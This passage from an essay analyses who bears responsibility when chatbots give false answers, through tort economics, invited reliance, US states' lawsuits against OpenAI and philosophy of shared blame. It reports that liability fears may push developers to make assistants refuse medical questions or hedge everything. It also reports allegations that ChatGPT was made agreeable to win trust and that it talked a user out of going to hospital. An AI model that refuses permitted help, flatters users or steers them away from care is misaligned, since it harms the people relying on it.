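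### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who began writing about the economics of accidents in the 1960s, is closely associated with the idea of the *least-cost avoider*, the party who can prevent an accident most cheaply. If a developer could prevent a $100 loss for $10 and a user could prevent it for $20, it would be wasteful for both to act. The law should give the developer a reason to prevent the loss by making it pay for it.

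In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff used this idea to argue against the Hand formula, which requires a judge to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of precautions. Under their test, the judge only decides which party was in the better position to make that comparison and act on it, and that party bears the loss. The developer is usually in the better position when a chatbot keeps giving the same false answer about medicines, because it can test thousands of questions and see the results, but the designer with the letter on her desk is better placed than the developer in her case.

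*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article about insuring developers of the most advanced AI, reports growing agreement among scholars, though with many caveats, that developers rather than users are the least-cost avoiders. The article does not argue for that view itself, and it covers much larger risks than a tax penalty.

Shavell warns that looking for a single party to prevent the harm can mislead when both sides should take precautions. In his numerical example, the total cost is $13 if the developer pays for everything, but the lowest possible total is $11. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that when several parties contribute to a system, any party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in safety. It criticizes current law for exposing the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of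 the component that caused the error. The pharmacist who passes on a chatbot's answer is exposed in much the same way.

### Can users tell how accurate the assistant is?

Two recent economic models seem to conflict on who should pay for an AI system's errors. Both concern a user, such as a doctor treating a patient, whose decision harms someone else.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) finds that full user liability works best if users judge the system's accuracy correctly. Users expect to pay less in damages with a more accurate system, so they will pay more for it, and the higher price rewards the developer for improving it. If users overestimate the system's accuracy, they take too little care, and moving some liability to the developer can help. It doesn't always help, because a more accurate system also makes users less careful, and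 a developer that has to pay for their mistakes may respond by investing less in accuracy.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume instead that users cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. Users won't pay more for an improvement they can't see, so a developer that faces no liability invests nothing. User liability still leads users to check sensibly, so it can be the better rule while the technology is unreliable enough for checking to be worth the effort. Once the technology is accurate enough, developer liability is better, because little is lost when users stop checking.

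The disagreement disappears when De Chiara and colleagues assume that users can see the assistant's accuracy, because full user liability then works best in their model too. So the argument for holding users liable depends on users knowing how often the assistant is wrong. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that most users don't know this, though a business that has tested the tool may.

De Chiara and colleagues also examine a rule under which the developer pays only if the user checked the answer. Users then check too much, because checking shifts liability to the developer. But if the assistant is so reliable that nobody checks, the developer never pays and has no reason to improve it further. This is a good argument against treating every failure to check as contributory negligence, a defense that helps only if courts reserve it for cases where the answer was worth checking.

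### Would full developer liability backfire?

If developers paid for every loss, users might stop taking care. Shavell's example shows this problem, and the contributory negligence defense is the standard solution. The danger is smaller for physical injuries, because money does not fully make up for harm such as internal bleeding, and lawsuits are unpleasant. Many people already accept answers unchecked when they have little prospect of compensation, so they are probably not thinking about liability. If so, reducing their damages won't lead them to check either.

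Strict liability might also raise prices. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, reasonable care adds $2, and the remaining accidents cost an average of $3 per unit. In a competitive market, Shavell's analysis gives a price of $12 under negligence and $15 under strict liability. A customer who values the product at $13 and overlooks the risk will buy it for $12, although its full cost is $15. She won't buy it under strict liability, because the price then includes the accident cost she overlooked.

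This reply is weaker for free chatbots, because the developer may restrict the free version instead of charging for it. If the developer does charge, someone who asks only for recipes helps pay for other people's medical questions. Smaller companies may struggle most. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes making careless deployers and users jointly liable for AI harms. It acknowledges that this could slow smaller firms down but holds that the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it.

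Lawsuits are expensive too. For a $500 loss, legal fees could easily exceed any savings from better incentives. Hylton (2013) cites a 2010 article in which Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky concluded that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products, and a reply by John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky defending product liability.

Over-cautious answers are a more serious worry. Shavell shows how uncertainty about what courts will decide can lead a company to take more care than is worthwhile. In his example, an accident costs $100. Moderate care costs $3 and leaves a 10 percent risk, while high care costs $5 and leaves a 9 percent risk. The extra $2 reduces expected accident losses by only $1, so moderate care is better for society. But suppose courts mistake moderate care for carelessness a third of the time, and high care only 5 percent of the time. Including expected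 damages, moderate care then costs the company $6.30 on average and high care $5.45, so it chooses high care. Doctors who order needless tests make the same calculation. A chatbot developer might have its assistant refuse medical questions or send everyone to a doctor for the same reason.

Under strict liability, a developer need not fear that a court will misjudge how careful it was, but it would still pay for harm from giving a false answer and not for harm from withholding a true one. Competition partly corrects this imbalance, because people abandon an assistant that refuses too much. California's risk-benefit test for defective designs also helps, because juries can consider the correct answers that a safer design would lose.

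Every rule works less well when users misjudge error rates. Someone with $50,000 at stake who believes that one answer in 100,000 is wrong expects to lose 50 cents on average, so she skips the check. If the true rate is one in 1,000, her expected loss is $50. Other users distrust the assistant too much and waste time checking trivial answers. Developers could help by publishing error rates by subject. Obidzinski and Oytana note that a monopolist has no reason to correct customers who overrate its product, though a competitor might. Liability gives the developer a reason to correct them, because their overconfidence then costs it money.

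### What nobody has measured

The error rates, checking costs and losses in the examples above are invented, and the two recent models contain no measured values either. Benchmarks record how often chatbots answer test questions wrongly, but applying Hand's formula requires the error rate for questions people actually ask, such as those about tax deadlines or drug combinations, and the share of those errors that lead to a loss. Developers can estimate the error rate from their conversation records, but the share that lead to a loss is harder to estimate because developers seldom learn what users did next.

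There is no good estimate of how much time and effort it takes an ordinary user to check an answer, or of how many errors checking catches. People outside the companies also don't know what it would cost a developer to prevent one more false answer, or how much harm is done when an assistant refuses a question it could have answered correctly. The effect of liability on behavior is uncertain even for older technologies. In 2002, Shavell described the research on whether liability reduces accidents as somewhat limited, and much of what he cited was about cars.

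Some cases can be decided without precise figures. If an assistant can look up a tax deadline on an official website for a fraction of a cent, the developer should have it do so at any plausible error rate. The error rate matters much more for the man with the blank box. He is careless if the assistant answers one such question in 1,000 falsely, but reasonable if it does so for one in 100,000, and he has no way of finding out which rate is correct.

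## Do developers who invite reliance keep their duties?

The man with the blank box cannot find out how often the assistant is wrong about medicines, but he may well have seen its developer promote it as a place to ask about his health. If so, the developer not only skipped an easy precaution but also wanted him to rely on the assistant. This is *invited reliance*, which a party encourages through its design, marketing or manner. It is the basis of the best moral argument that a user's trust does not excuse the developer.

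### The argument step by step

1. The developer foresees that many users will act on the assistant's answers without checking them.
2. It encourages them to do so through how it designs and promotes the assistant.
3. It benefits when they do.
4. It can make their reliance less dangerous at a reasonable cost.
5. Anyone in that position has a duty to take reasonable care that the reliance they encourage is safe.
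6. A duty to make reliance safe does not lapse because someone relies.
7. The user's trust is therefore something the developer's duty covers, and not an excuse from it.

Foreseeing that users will rely on a chatbot would not by itself give its developer a duty to protect them. A novelist can foresee that some reader will try a character's home remedy, but she has not encouraged anyone to, and few people would say she must test it. Profit mainly affects how much care it is fair to demand, since a charity that gave away a medical chatbot would owe its users care too. People pay for an assistant largely because it saves them from looking things up, so it is reasonable to expect the developer to spend some of that money on making unchecked answers safer.

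The sixth step is a reply to the complaint about careless users. The owner of a swimming pool hires a lifeguard partly because some people overestimate how well they swim. If the lifeguard is missing and someone drowns, the owner can't defend himself by saying that the swimmer overestimated her ability.

The developer only has to take reasonable care, so a developer that has done so is not at fault for the errors that remain. The argument does not settle whether the user was careless too or whether a court should reduce the damages.

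### Why leading someone to rely creates a duty

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people can acquire obligations by creating expectations, even if they never promise anything. Under his principle of due care, we must not carelessly lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what we will do when we have good reason to think they would lose significantly by relying on those expectations. His principle of loss prevention requires anyone who has created such an expectation, intentionally or carelessly, to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, such as giving a timely warning or doing what the other person expected.

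Scanlon was writing about expectations of people's conduct, not of facts such as a tax deadline. But the designer also expects the developer to have taken sensible steps to get routine dates right. If the developer led her to expect this but didn't take those steps, Scanlon's principles apply almost directly. They protect only reasonable expectations, so they would not help someone who thought a chatbot could never be wrong.

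Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) supports a duty even where nobody invited reliance. Goodin argues that we have a special responsibility to protect people whose interests are vulnerable to our choices, and that this responsibility grows with how much we can affect those interests. On this view, the developer owes more to the man on blood thinners than to the designer, because a false answer can do him more harm. Goodin also argues that dependence is most open to exploitation when the weaker party needs something, can get it only from one stronger party, and has no control over whether that party provides it. A patient with a pharmacy nearby is not in that position, but someone who can't afford a doctor may be close to it.

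Vulnerability alone provides little reason to single out the developer, because the man's interests are also vulnerable to the choices of his doctor, his pharmacist and the painkiller's manufacturer. Goodin's principle gives all of them some responsibility. The invitation does provide a reason, because the developer encouraged the man to ask its assistant instead of them.

In papers published in 2005, the philosophers Edward Hinchman and Richard Moran both argued that telling someone something differs from giving them evidence. Someone who misreads a footprint has no complaint against the person who left it. But a speaker who tells you the way to the station invites you to trust her, in Hinchman's account, and takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, in Moran's. If you get lost, she has let you down, and it sounds wrong for her to reply that you should have checked, because she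 invited you to take her word for it.

A chatbot can't take responsibility for anything, so its answer doesn't count as telling in this sense unless a person or company takes responsibility for it. One solution is to treat the answer as the company's own statement. The Munich court did this with Google's summary, but the UK taskforce doubted that an English court would do it with a developer. A less ambitious solution is to look at what people at the company say about the assistant. When an executive tells the public that a product is good at something, that is ordinary human telling, and it invites trust in the product. This is enough for the second step of the argument, but the argument then depends on what the company has said.

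### Duties that exist because people harm themselves

Courts have dealt with defendants who blamed a victim for the conduct they were supposed to guard against. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), Martin Lynch took his own life in a London police cell. The officers knew he might try, but they had failed to take a precaution. The police admitted being careless but argued that Lynch was of sound mind and that his own choice had caused his death.

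The House of Lords rejected this argument by four votes to one. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that a duty to guard against an act would make no sense if the act broke the causal link between the carelessness and the loss. The judges still halved the damages because Lynch shared responsibility for his death. Hoffmann refused to hold him wholly responsible, since that would amount to saying that the police had owed him no duty.

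The New Jersey Supreme Court went further in *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972). John Bexiga, a young factory worker, fed metal discs by hand into a punch press that the manufacturer had sold without a guard. He pressed the foot pedal while his hand was under the ram and lost fingers. The court sent the case back for trial and ruled that the manufacturer could not use contributory negligence as a defense, because Bexiga's mistake was "the very eventuality the safety devices were designed to guard against".

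Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer out of habit is more like Bexiga, who made a slip in repetitive work, than like Lynch, who acted deliberately. In the tax case, the equivalent of the guard would be having the assistant look up the deadline on an official website. If a court followed *Bexiga*, it would not reduce the designer's damages for trusting the date. If it followed *Reeves*, it could reduce them, but a user who merely believed a false answer should hardly bear more than Lynch's half, unless he had ignored a clear warning.

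Both decisions depend on facts that are missing from the chatbot cases. The Lords stressed that the law rarely requires anyone to protect a sane adult from himself, and that the police had this duty because Lynch was in their custody. Chatbot users can close the app, while factory workers, as the New Jersey court explained in *Suter v. San Angelo Foundry & Machine Co.* (1979), have no meaningful choice about the machines they use.

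But the developer's duty is also less demanding. The police had to stop a man from carrying out his own decision. The developer only has to take care not to supply a false answer that leads to harm, and people owe each other that kind of care whether or not one has the other in custody.

### What developers tell users

Developers give users conflicting messages about whether to rely on their assistants. OpenAI tells people in its terms of use to evaluate output for accuracy before using it. The terms also include a clause against relying on output as a sole source of truth, and Newsbeast's *Η OpenAI αποποιείται την ευθύνη, κάνοντας λόγο για «κατάχρηση» του ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's lawyers in the *Raine* case presented this clause as a limit on the company's liability. Anthropic was stricter in its 2025 consumer terms, telling users not to rely on any output without independently confirming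 it. If the designer had followed that instruction, she would have had to find the official deadline herself and would have had no reason to ask the assistant.

OpenAI's marketing gives a different impression. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes one campaign in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre family farm by diagnosing crop problems and keeping business records, and another in which it prices products and handles staff issues for a family tamale business. It also reproduces social media posts that, according to the state, encourage people to trust ChatGPT to help manage their healthcare, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state says the advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

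OpenAI could call some of this *puffery*, the legal term for praise so vague or exaggerated that no sensible person takes it as a factual promise. The term fairly describes the claim about a pocketful of experts. The farm campaign is more specific, but it doesn't promise a correct tax deadline. The marketing is therefore good evidence that OpenAI encourages people to use ChatGPT for practical and medical questions, but weaker evidence that it encourages them to accept a particular answer without checking it.

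Developers also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. These show what kind of reliance the developer has in mind, although they do little to invite it because few users read them. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a confident wrong answer below everything else, including no answer. It also asked its models to be extra cautious where over-reliance on mistaken advice could do serious damage, which shows that it had foreseen the problem.

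Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says more explicitly that people can sensibly depend on sources they cannot check themselves, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. It also asks Claude to give frank advice suited to the person's situation and to avoid needless caveats. This is a reasonable ideal for an assistant, but it is hard to reconcile with terms that tell people to confirm everything.

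OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also acknowledged over-reliance in public. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Oregon's lawsuit against the company quotes him as saying that "people rely on ChatGPT too much" and that this "feels really bad to me". He was talking about young people who consult ChatGPT on every decision, not about false answers. His remark is still strong evidence that OpenAI foresaw over-reliance, and it also suggests that the company does not want every kind of reliance it gets.

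When a company's terms conflict with its marketing, whichever shapes users' expectations should count for more. For most people, that is the marketing, along with the experience of getting direct answers in a confident and friendly tone. In *Gran Gelato*, a company's damages were not reduced for relying on a reply as the other side intended. A court that followed that case would also have to decide whether the terms or the marketing reflected the developer's real intention.

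### The states' lawsuits over marketing

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman as a defendant. OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

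The complaint has ten counts, ranging from negligence to public nuisance. In the count most relevant to invited reliance, the state accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers, in part by claiming that ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks while knowing that it often gives false information. Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to the consumer's detriment. The state can therefore win on this count without producing a user who believed a particular advertisement.

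Users' carelessness still matters. OpenAI can argue that reasonable consumers know chatbots make mistakes. A separate count accuses the company of unfair practices, and there Florida must show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. OpenAI can reply that they could have checked the chatbot's answers. The experiments on over-reliance would help Florida more against the first argument than the second, because many people can check a simple fact if they try.

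OpenAI can also point to the notice in the app, which discloses what the advertisements allegedly left out. But the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, said in its 1983 policy statement on deception that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim. Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to the agency's interpretations.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults as well as hurting children, and they say the harms were foreseeable (Arab News, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*). They also claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to earn users' trust (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT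 harms young users*, 2026). If they prove this, they will have shown that the product itself invites every user to rely on it, including those who never saw an advertisement.

Texas sued later that month, and Oregon sued on November 17. In a statement reprinted in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the Texas attorney general's office suggests that users do not learn of the risk of inaccurate output. That is hard to reconcile with the notice on the screen, and Texas would have a stronger argument if it said that the notice doesn't work. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the October suits by saying that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

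No court has tested any of these allegations at trial, and most of them concern children, self-harm and violence, not adults who believed a false fact. Some of the evidence is also weaker than the states suggest. The Florida Attorney General cites the medical trial by Bean and colleagues to show that AI misdiagnoses people. But the models in that trial did well when tested without users, so the trial better supports the criticism that a company shouldn't promote its assistant for health questions without testing it with ordinary people.

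### Does making a useful tool invite every use of it?

Commenting on the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). The point applies beyond that case. A company that sells kitchen knives does not invite people to open paint cans with them, even though it knows that some will.

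This is a good reply when the developer tries to prevent the use, as with violence, but it is much less convincing for a tax question. The knife company has no part in the decision to open a paint can, whereas the developer decides whether and how its assistant answers tax questions. If the assistant gives the designer and everyone else who asks a date without qualification, the developer has encouraged her to use it.

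Still, the argument works only for kinds of questions that the developer promotes or knows its assistant routinely answers. Not every answer is an invitation to rely on the assistant, since users can manipulate it into saying things its developer worked hard to prevent, and a very unusual question may get an answer that nobody at the company could have anticipated. The argument also applies less directly when a pharmacy chain offers the developer's model under the chain's name. The pharmacy then invites the patient's trust, and the developer is responsible mainly for what it led the pharmacy to expect.

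### May adults take their own risks?

Some people would rather have a quick answer that is occasionally wrong than spend time checking, and a developer can say it respects this choice. Treating all adults as if they need protection from a chatbot is condescending and could deprive people of a service they value.

John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought a bystander could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought people should warn him and let him decide.

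The man in the medicine case asked whether there was a danger and got a false answer, so he did not choose to risk a hemorrhage for convenience. The answer left him less able to make his own choice than if he had never asked. The objection is stronger for a user who knows roughly how often the assistant is wrong and decides that checking isn't worth the trouble. A developer that wants to appeal to users' freedom to take risks should therefore publish its error rates, so that users know what risk they are taking.

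Respect for autonomy is also a reason against refusing to discuss medicines, but not against having the assistant consult an official source, because doing so takes no choice away from anyone.

### Does a warning withdraw the invitation?

Under Scanlon's principle of loss prevention, someone who has led others to expect an action may warn them instead of performing it. A developer could therefore accept the whole argument and reply that it has met its duty by notifying users that the chatbot can make mistakes.

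In *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, the philosopher Mark MacCarthy (2025) imagines a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers should not rely on them. Few people would think the announcement excused the company. The comparison works because a car without dependable brakes can't do what people buy it for, and much the same is true of an assistant whose answers can't be relied on. But carmakers know how to build brakes that almost never fail, while no developer can yet prevent every false answer. Developers can therefore legitimately give some warning, provided they have also reduced the errors they can prevent.

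A warning prevents a loss only if it changes what people expect, and experiments on general warnings suggest that the usual notice hardly does so. The developer knows this or could easily find out, yet it keeps encouraging reliance with each direct answer, while the same small print sits below. Warnings inside the answers are rare. MacCarthy cites a study in which fewer than 1 percent of 2025 models' answers to medical questions included one. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosure seems to give organizations only limited legal protection, because responsibility has depended on how they verified AI output, not only on whether they admitted it could be wrong.

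On September 28, 2026, Florida requested a temporary order that would bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's reliability and require it to warn that ChatGPT is "unsafe, unreliable, and inaccurate", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) interprets the request to mean that footnotes saying AI can make mistakes would not satisfy the state. But a stronger general warning would have the same defect as the current one, because it would appear with correct and incorrect answers alike.

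A specific warning is different. If the assistant had told the man that painkillers of this type can cause bleeding in people on blood thinners, and that he should call a pharmacist before taking one, the developer would have withdrawn its invitation to rely on the answer alone and given him the information he needed.

### Would more hedging hurt careful users?

A developer that fears liability may have its assistant qualify everything. This would hurt careful users most, because they already check important answers and would have to read through caveats to reach them. They would also lose information, since they couldn't tell which answers to check if the assistant sounded equally doubtful about all of them.

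Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions about medicines and gets 10 wrong. If it adds the same caveat to all of them, a user who sees the caveat knows only that the chance of error is 1 percent. Now suppose it adds a caveat only to the 50 answers it is least sure of, and that these include 8 of the 10 errors. An answer with a caveat then has a 16 percent chance of being wrong, and an answer without one has about a 0.2 percent chance. Users can catch most of the errors by checking 50 answers instead of 1,000.

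The duty to make reliance safer therefore doesn't require heavy hedging, and heavy hedging may even breach it. But selective caveats require a usable measure of the assistant's uncertainty, which developers still find difficult to provide. Selective caveats also make errors in unmarked answers more dangerous, because users who learn that a caveat means doubt will trust answers without one even more. A developer that marks doubtful answers therefore has a stronger duty to get the unmarked ones right.

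### Which kinds of reliance the argument covers

The argument is strongest when someone asks the kind of ordinary question the developer encourages, gets a direct answer and has no sign that it is wrong. This is true of the designer, if she has seen no other date, and of the man whose box is blank. He had more reason to check, given what was at stake, and a court might reduce his damages for that. But he did what the developer wanted people to do, and the developer could have made doing so safer.

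If the box carries a plain warning, the argument applies to only part of what happened. The developer still had a duty to prevent the false answer, because it owed that duty to everyone who might ask, even before the man picked up the box. But it did not encourage him to disregard a manufacturer's warning, so he is responsible for doing that, and it is a fair reason to reduce his compensation. The designer with the tax authority's letter open on her desk has an even weaker case, since she can hardly claim it was reasonable to expect the assistant to know the deadline better than the authority did.

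However, the developer's invitation to rely on the assistant can extend to interpreting a warning, if the user asks about it. Suppose the man had typed out the warning on the box and the assistant had replied that it didn't apply to him. He would have taken the warning seriously and relied on the assistant to interpret it, which is an ordinary use of a product that explains things. Scott Winters similarly alleges that ChatGPT talked him out of following his church members' advice to go to the hospital.

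The argument doesn't apply when the assistant gives a clear and specific warning and the user goes ahead anyway, or when he gets an answer by lying about what he wants it for. Such a user can no longer say that he was only doing what the developer had encouraged him to do. The developer may still have duties to him if it could foresee what he did, as with the misuse defense.

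## Does blaming the user leave less blame for the developer?

If a chatbot gives a man a false answer and he disregards a plain warning on a painkiller box, he is to blame for disregarding it. People often say that responsibility then "shifts" from the chatbot's developer to the user, leaving the developer less to blame. The word "shifts" assumes the *fixed-total view*, on which blame for an event is a set quantity, so that more for one party means less for another.

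Compensation covers a finite loss, so the more of it the user bears, the less the developer owes. If blame worked the same way, a developer could reduce its own blame by showing how careless the user was, even if it could not defend its own conduct.

### Why blame is not a fixed quantity

Suppose a swindler sells worthless bonds to two people for $10,000 each, using the same forged certificates. One buyer takes his certificate to a bank, which misses the forgery. The other buyer's brother shows her a newspaper article about the fraud, and she ignores it. The swindler told both buyers the same lie for the same reason, yet on the fixed-total view he is less to blame for her loss than for the careful buyer's, because part of the blame is hers. If a victim's foolishness made him less guilty, he could reduce his guilt by looking for gullible people, but most of us think that targeting them makes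 a swindler worse.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman criticized the fixed-total view in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985). He observed that talk of sharing suggests there is "just so much responsibility to go around", so that each person's portion shrinks as more people become involved. He denied that this ever happens. If two gunmen independently shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, it would be strange if each deserved only half the blame he would have deserved alone. Regardless of the other man's shot, each gunman fired, was in control of himself and knew what would happen.

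Derek Parfit found a related mistake in the way people decide what to do. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a hundred miners in a flooding shaft who can be saved if four people stand on a platform, where their weight will raise a lift. A volunteer could be one of the four, or he could let someone else take his place and save ten other people by himself. If he credits himself with a quarter of the hundred, a way of counting Parfit called the "Share-of-the-Total View", joining seems better because he would save 25 people instead of ten. But if he goes elsewhere, 110 people survive instead of 100.

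A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose an error in its assistant will cost users $200,000 and would cost $150,000 to fix. The developer considers users half to blame because they don't check, so it counts only $100,000 of the loss as its own and decides the fix is too expensive. But the fix would prevent the whole $200,000 loss. Parfit was writing about what people should do, not how much to blame them afterwards, so his argument applies more directly to the developer's duty than to its blame.

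### Dividing responsibility by causal contribution

A better argument for dividing responsibility starts from causes. Either gunman's bullet was enough to kill, but in the medicine case neither mistake was enough by itself. The man would have been unharmed if the assistant had told him the truth or if he had heeded the box. Suppose, similarly, that the gunmen's victim could have survived one bullet but not two. Each gunman then only contributed to the death, so he seems less responsible for it than a killer who needed no help.

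Zimmerman disagreed. He pointed out that even a lone gunman depends on other conditions, such as a clear line of fire, and he saw no reason to treat a second gunman's help differently.

Courts usually hold a defendant liable for all of a loss or none of it. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that the law of civil wrongs exists to make people repair the harm they have wrongly done.

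His method can produce exact figures. In one example, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause a crash, which had a probability of 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain. *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017), which corrects the original figures, attributes about 82 percent of the crash to the drunkenness (0.9 divided by 1.1) and about 18 percent to the rain. Nobody has real figures of this kind for chatbots, but if a false answer about medicines gave a 30 percent chance of harm and ignoring the box a 10 percent chance, the same calculation would make the developer liable for $75,000 of a $100,000 loss.

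Despite the resemblance, this differs from the fixed-total view, which Kaiserman rejects, because one party's responsibility can fall without anyone else's rising. The storm reduces the driver's contribution to 82 percent, but no one can blame a storm, so the other 18 percent of the responsibility doesn't shift to anybody. A user's mistake can reduce the developer's contribution in the same way, whether or not the user is to blame for it.

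His rule would be hard on some victims. If the drunk driver hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian would apparently bear 18 percent of the loss because it was raining. Causal contribution is also a poor measure of blame. For example, a gunman who expects his shot to kill is no less blameworthy if the victim is strong enough to survive it.

The result also depends on what counts as a cause. In "Responsibility and Language" (1955), the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that when we decide who is responsible, we treat some facts as background. He argued that our views about what is "normal and proper" determine which facts those are. We don't say that a man died because he wasn't wearing a bulletproof vest, since people don't normally wear one.

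Much of the disagreement about over-reliance is about when the user's conduct is a cause of the loss and when it is only background. If it is normal and proper to accept a routine answer without checking it, the user's failure to check is background and the false answer is the cause. Experiments on over-reliance suggest that accepting answers unchecked is at least common. Whether it is also proper depends on the stakes and how easily the user could check. Ignoring a plain warning about one's own medicine is much harder to treat as background.

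### What courts divide when they divide fault

American juries seem to accept that blame has a fixed total whenever they assign percentages of fault that add up to 100, as the jury did in the Florida case about Tesla's Autopilot. If blame isn't a fixed quantity, it may be unclear what those jurors were dividing.

One reply is that the jurors were dividing the victims' loss, which somebody had to bear. The same jury also ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages, which punished the company's conduct and were not a share of that loss. Criminal courts, which have no loss to divide, don't split punishment among offenders either. If two people rob a bank together, each can receive a full sentence for robbery.

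Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution, and a court can still reduce the damages if the user was careless. The percentage of the damages that the company must pay therefore can't measure its share of the blame, because it may not be to blame at all.

But courts do consider blame when they divide a loss. *Apportionment in Private Law* mentions two common criteria, the parties' "relative fault" and the "causal potency" of their conduct, and calls such criteria "notoriously difficult to apply". Anyone who makes this reply therefore has to explain how a court can compare two people's faults without dividing a fixed amount of fault between them.

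A developer's percentage of the blame is smaller if the user was reckless than if the user was merely forgetful, but the developer's testing was just as careless in either case. Similarly, if two travelers split a baggage charge by weight, the one with a 20-kilogram suitcase pays two-thirds when the other suitcase weighs 10 kilograms. If a third traveler adds a 30-kilogram suitcase, the first traveler's share falls to one-third, although the first suitcase is no lighter.

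In states with a cutoff, the developer owes nothing if the user's share of the fault is too high. When a developer wins this way, the jury may have found only that the user was more at fault than the developer, although the developer will naturally say that the jury found the user responsible.

### Are listeners responsible for what they infer?

Some philosophers and lawyers have argued that a listener is partly responsible for being deceived if he drew the false conclusion himself. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (Barber, 2019) uses as an example a traditional story about the fourth-century bishop Athanasius. He is fleeing by boat when his pursuers, who don't recognize him, ask whether he has seen Athanasius. He misleads them by truthfully replying that Athanasius is near and that they will soon pass him if they hurry.

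Many people think that misleading someone in this way is less wrong than lying. In *Lying, Misleading, and Falsely Denying* (2001), the legal scholar Green finds the same attitude in American criminal law, where perjury requires a literally false statement but several kinds of fraud require only deception. One explanation, which the philosopher Jonathan Adler discussed in "Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating" (1997), is that listeners are responsible for their own inferences. Green calls this principle *caveat auditor*, or "listener beware".

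*Bronston v. United States* (1973) shows how one person's responsibility can reduce another's in court. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered truthfully that his company had once had one, without mentioning his own. The US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because it was the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and press him.

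A trial lawyer can ask further questions and has every reason to expect evasion, but most listeners are not in that position. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is no better than lying, all else being equal. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, draws on her work for two replies to the idea that a misled listener shares the responsibility. The first, which the swindler illustrates, is that harming someone does not generally become less bad in proportion to the victim's own responsibility for the harm. The second, for which he also cites Adler, is that listeners have little choice about drawing inferences from what is said, because conversation depends on assuming that the other person is trying to be helpful.

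An example of Barber's supports the second reply. A man sabotages someone's parachute, and the victim asks him whether he packed it properly. The man answers sarcastically that he tied a knot in it and stuffed it in. His answer is literally true, but nobody would say that the victim should have been more careful about what he inferred.

Webber still thinks society should condemn lying more strongly than misleading, because we can go on relying on a misleader's direct statements but can't rely on a liar at all. This reason doesn't depend on how much of the blame the victim deserves, so one can think lying is worse without accepting *caveat auditor*.

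The principle would rarely help a chatbot's developer even if it were sound. The designer asked when her tax return was due, and the assistant gave her a date, so she didn't have to work it out from a hint. A listener only has to believe a plain false statement to be misled by it. If that were enough to make the listener share the blame, the principle would excuse liars too.

A chatbot can also mislead with true sentences. Asked about taking the painkiller with a blood thinner, it might reply that pharmacies sell the drug without a prescription and that most adults tolerate it well. The man would infer that the drug was safe for him. His inference would be as natural as the parachutist's, because a reply that leaves out the blood thinner suggests that it doesn't matter.

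Users are easier to criticize when they take a fluent, confident answer as a sign that someone has checked it. People accept what others tell them partly because doubting someone openly can be insulting. Looking up a chatbot's answer insults nobody, so a user has less excuse than an ordinary listener for not checking. That may make the user more careless, but it doesn't excuse a developer that let its assistant sound confident about subjects nobody had tested it on.

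### Why a careless speaker differs from a liar

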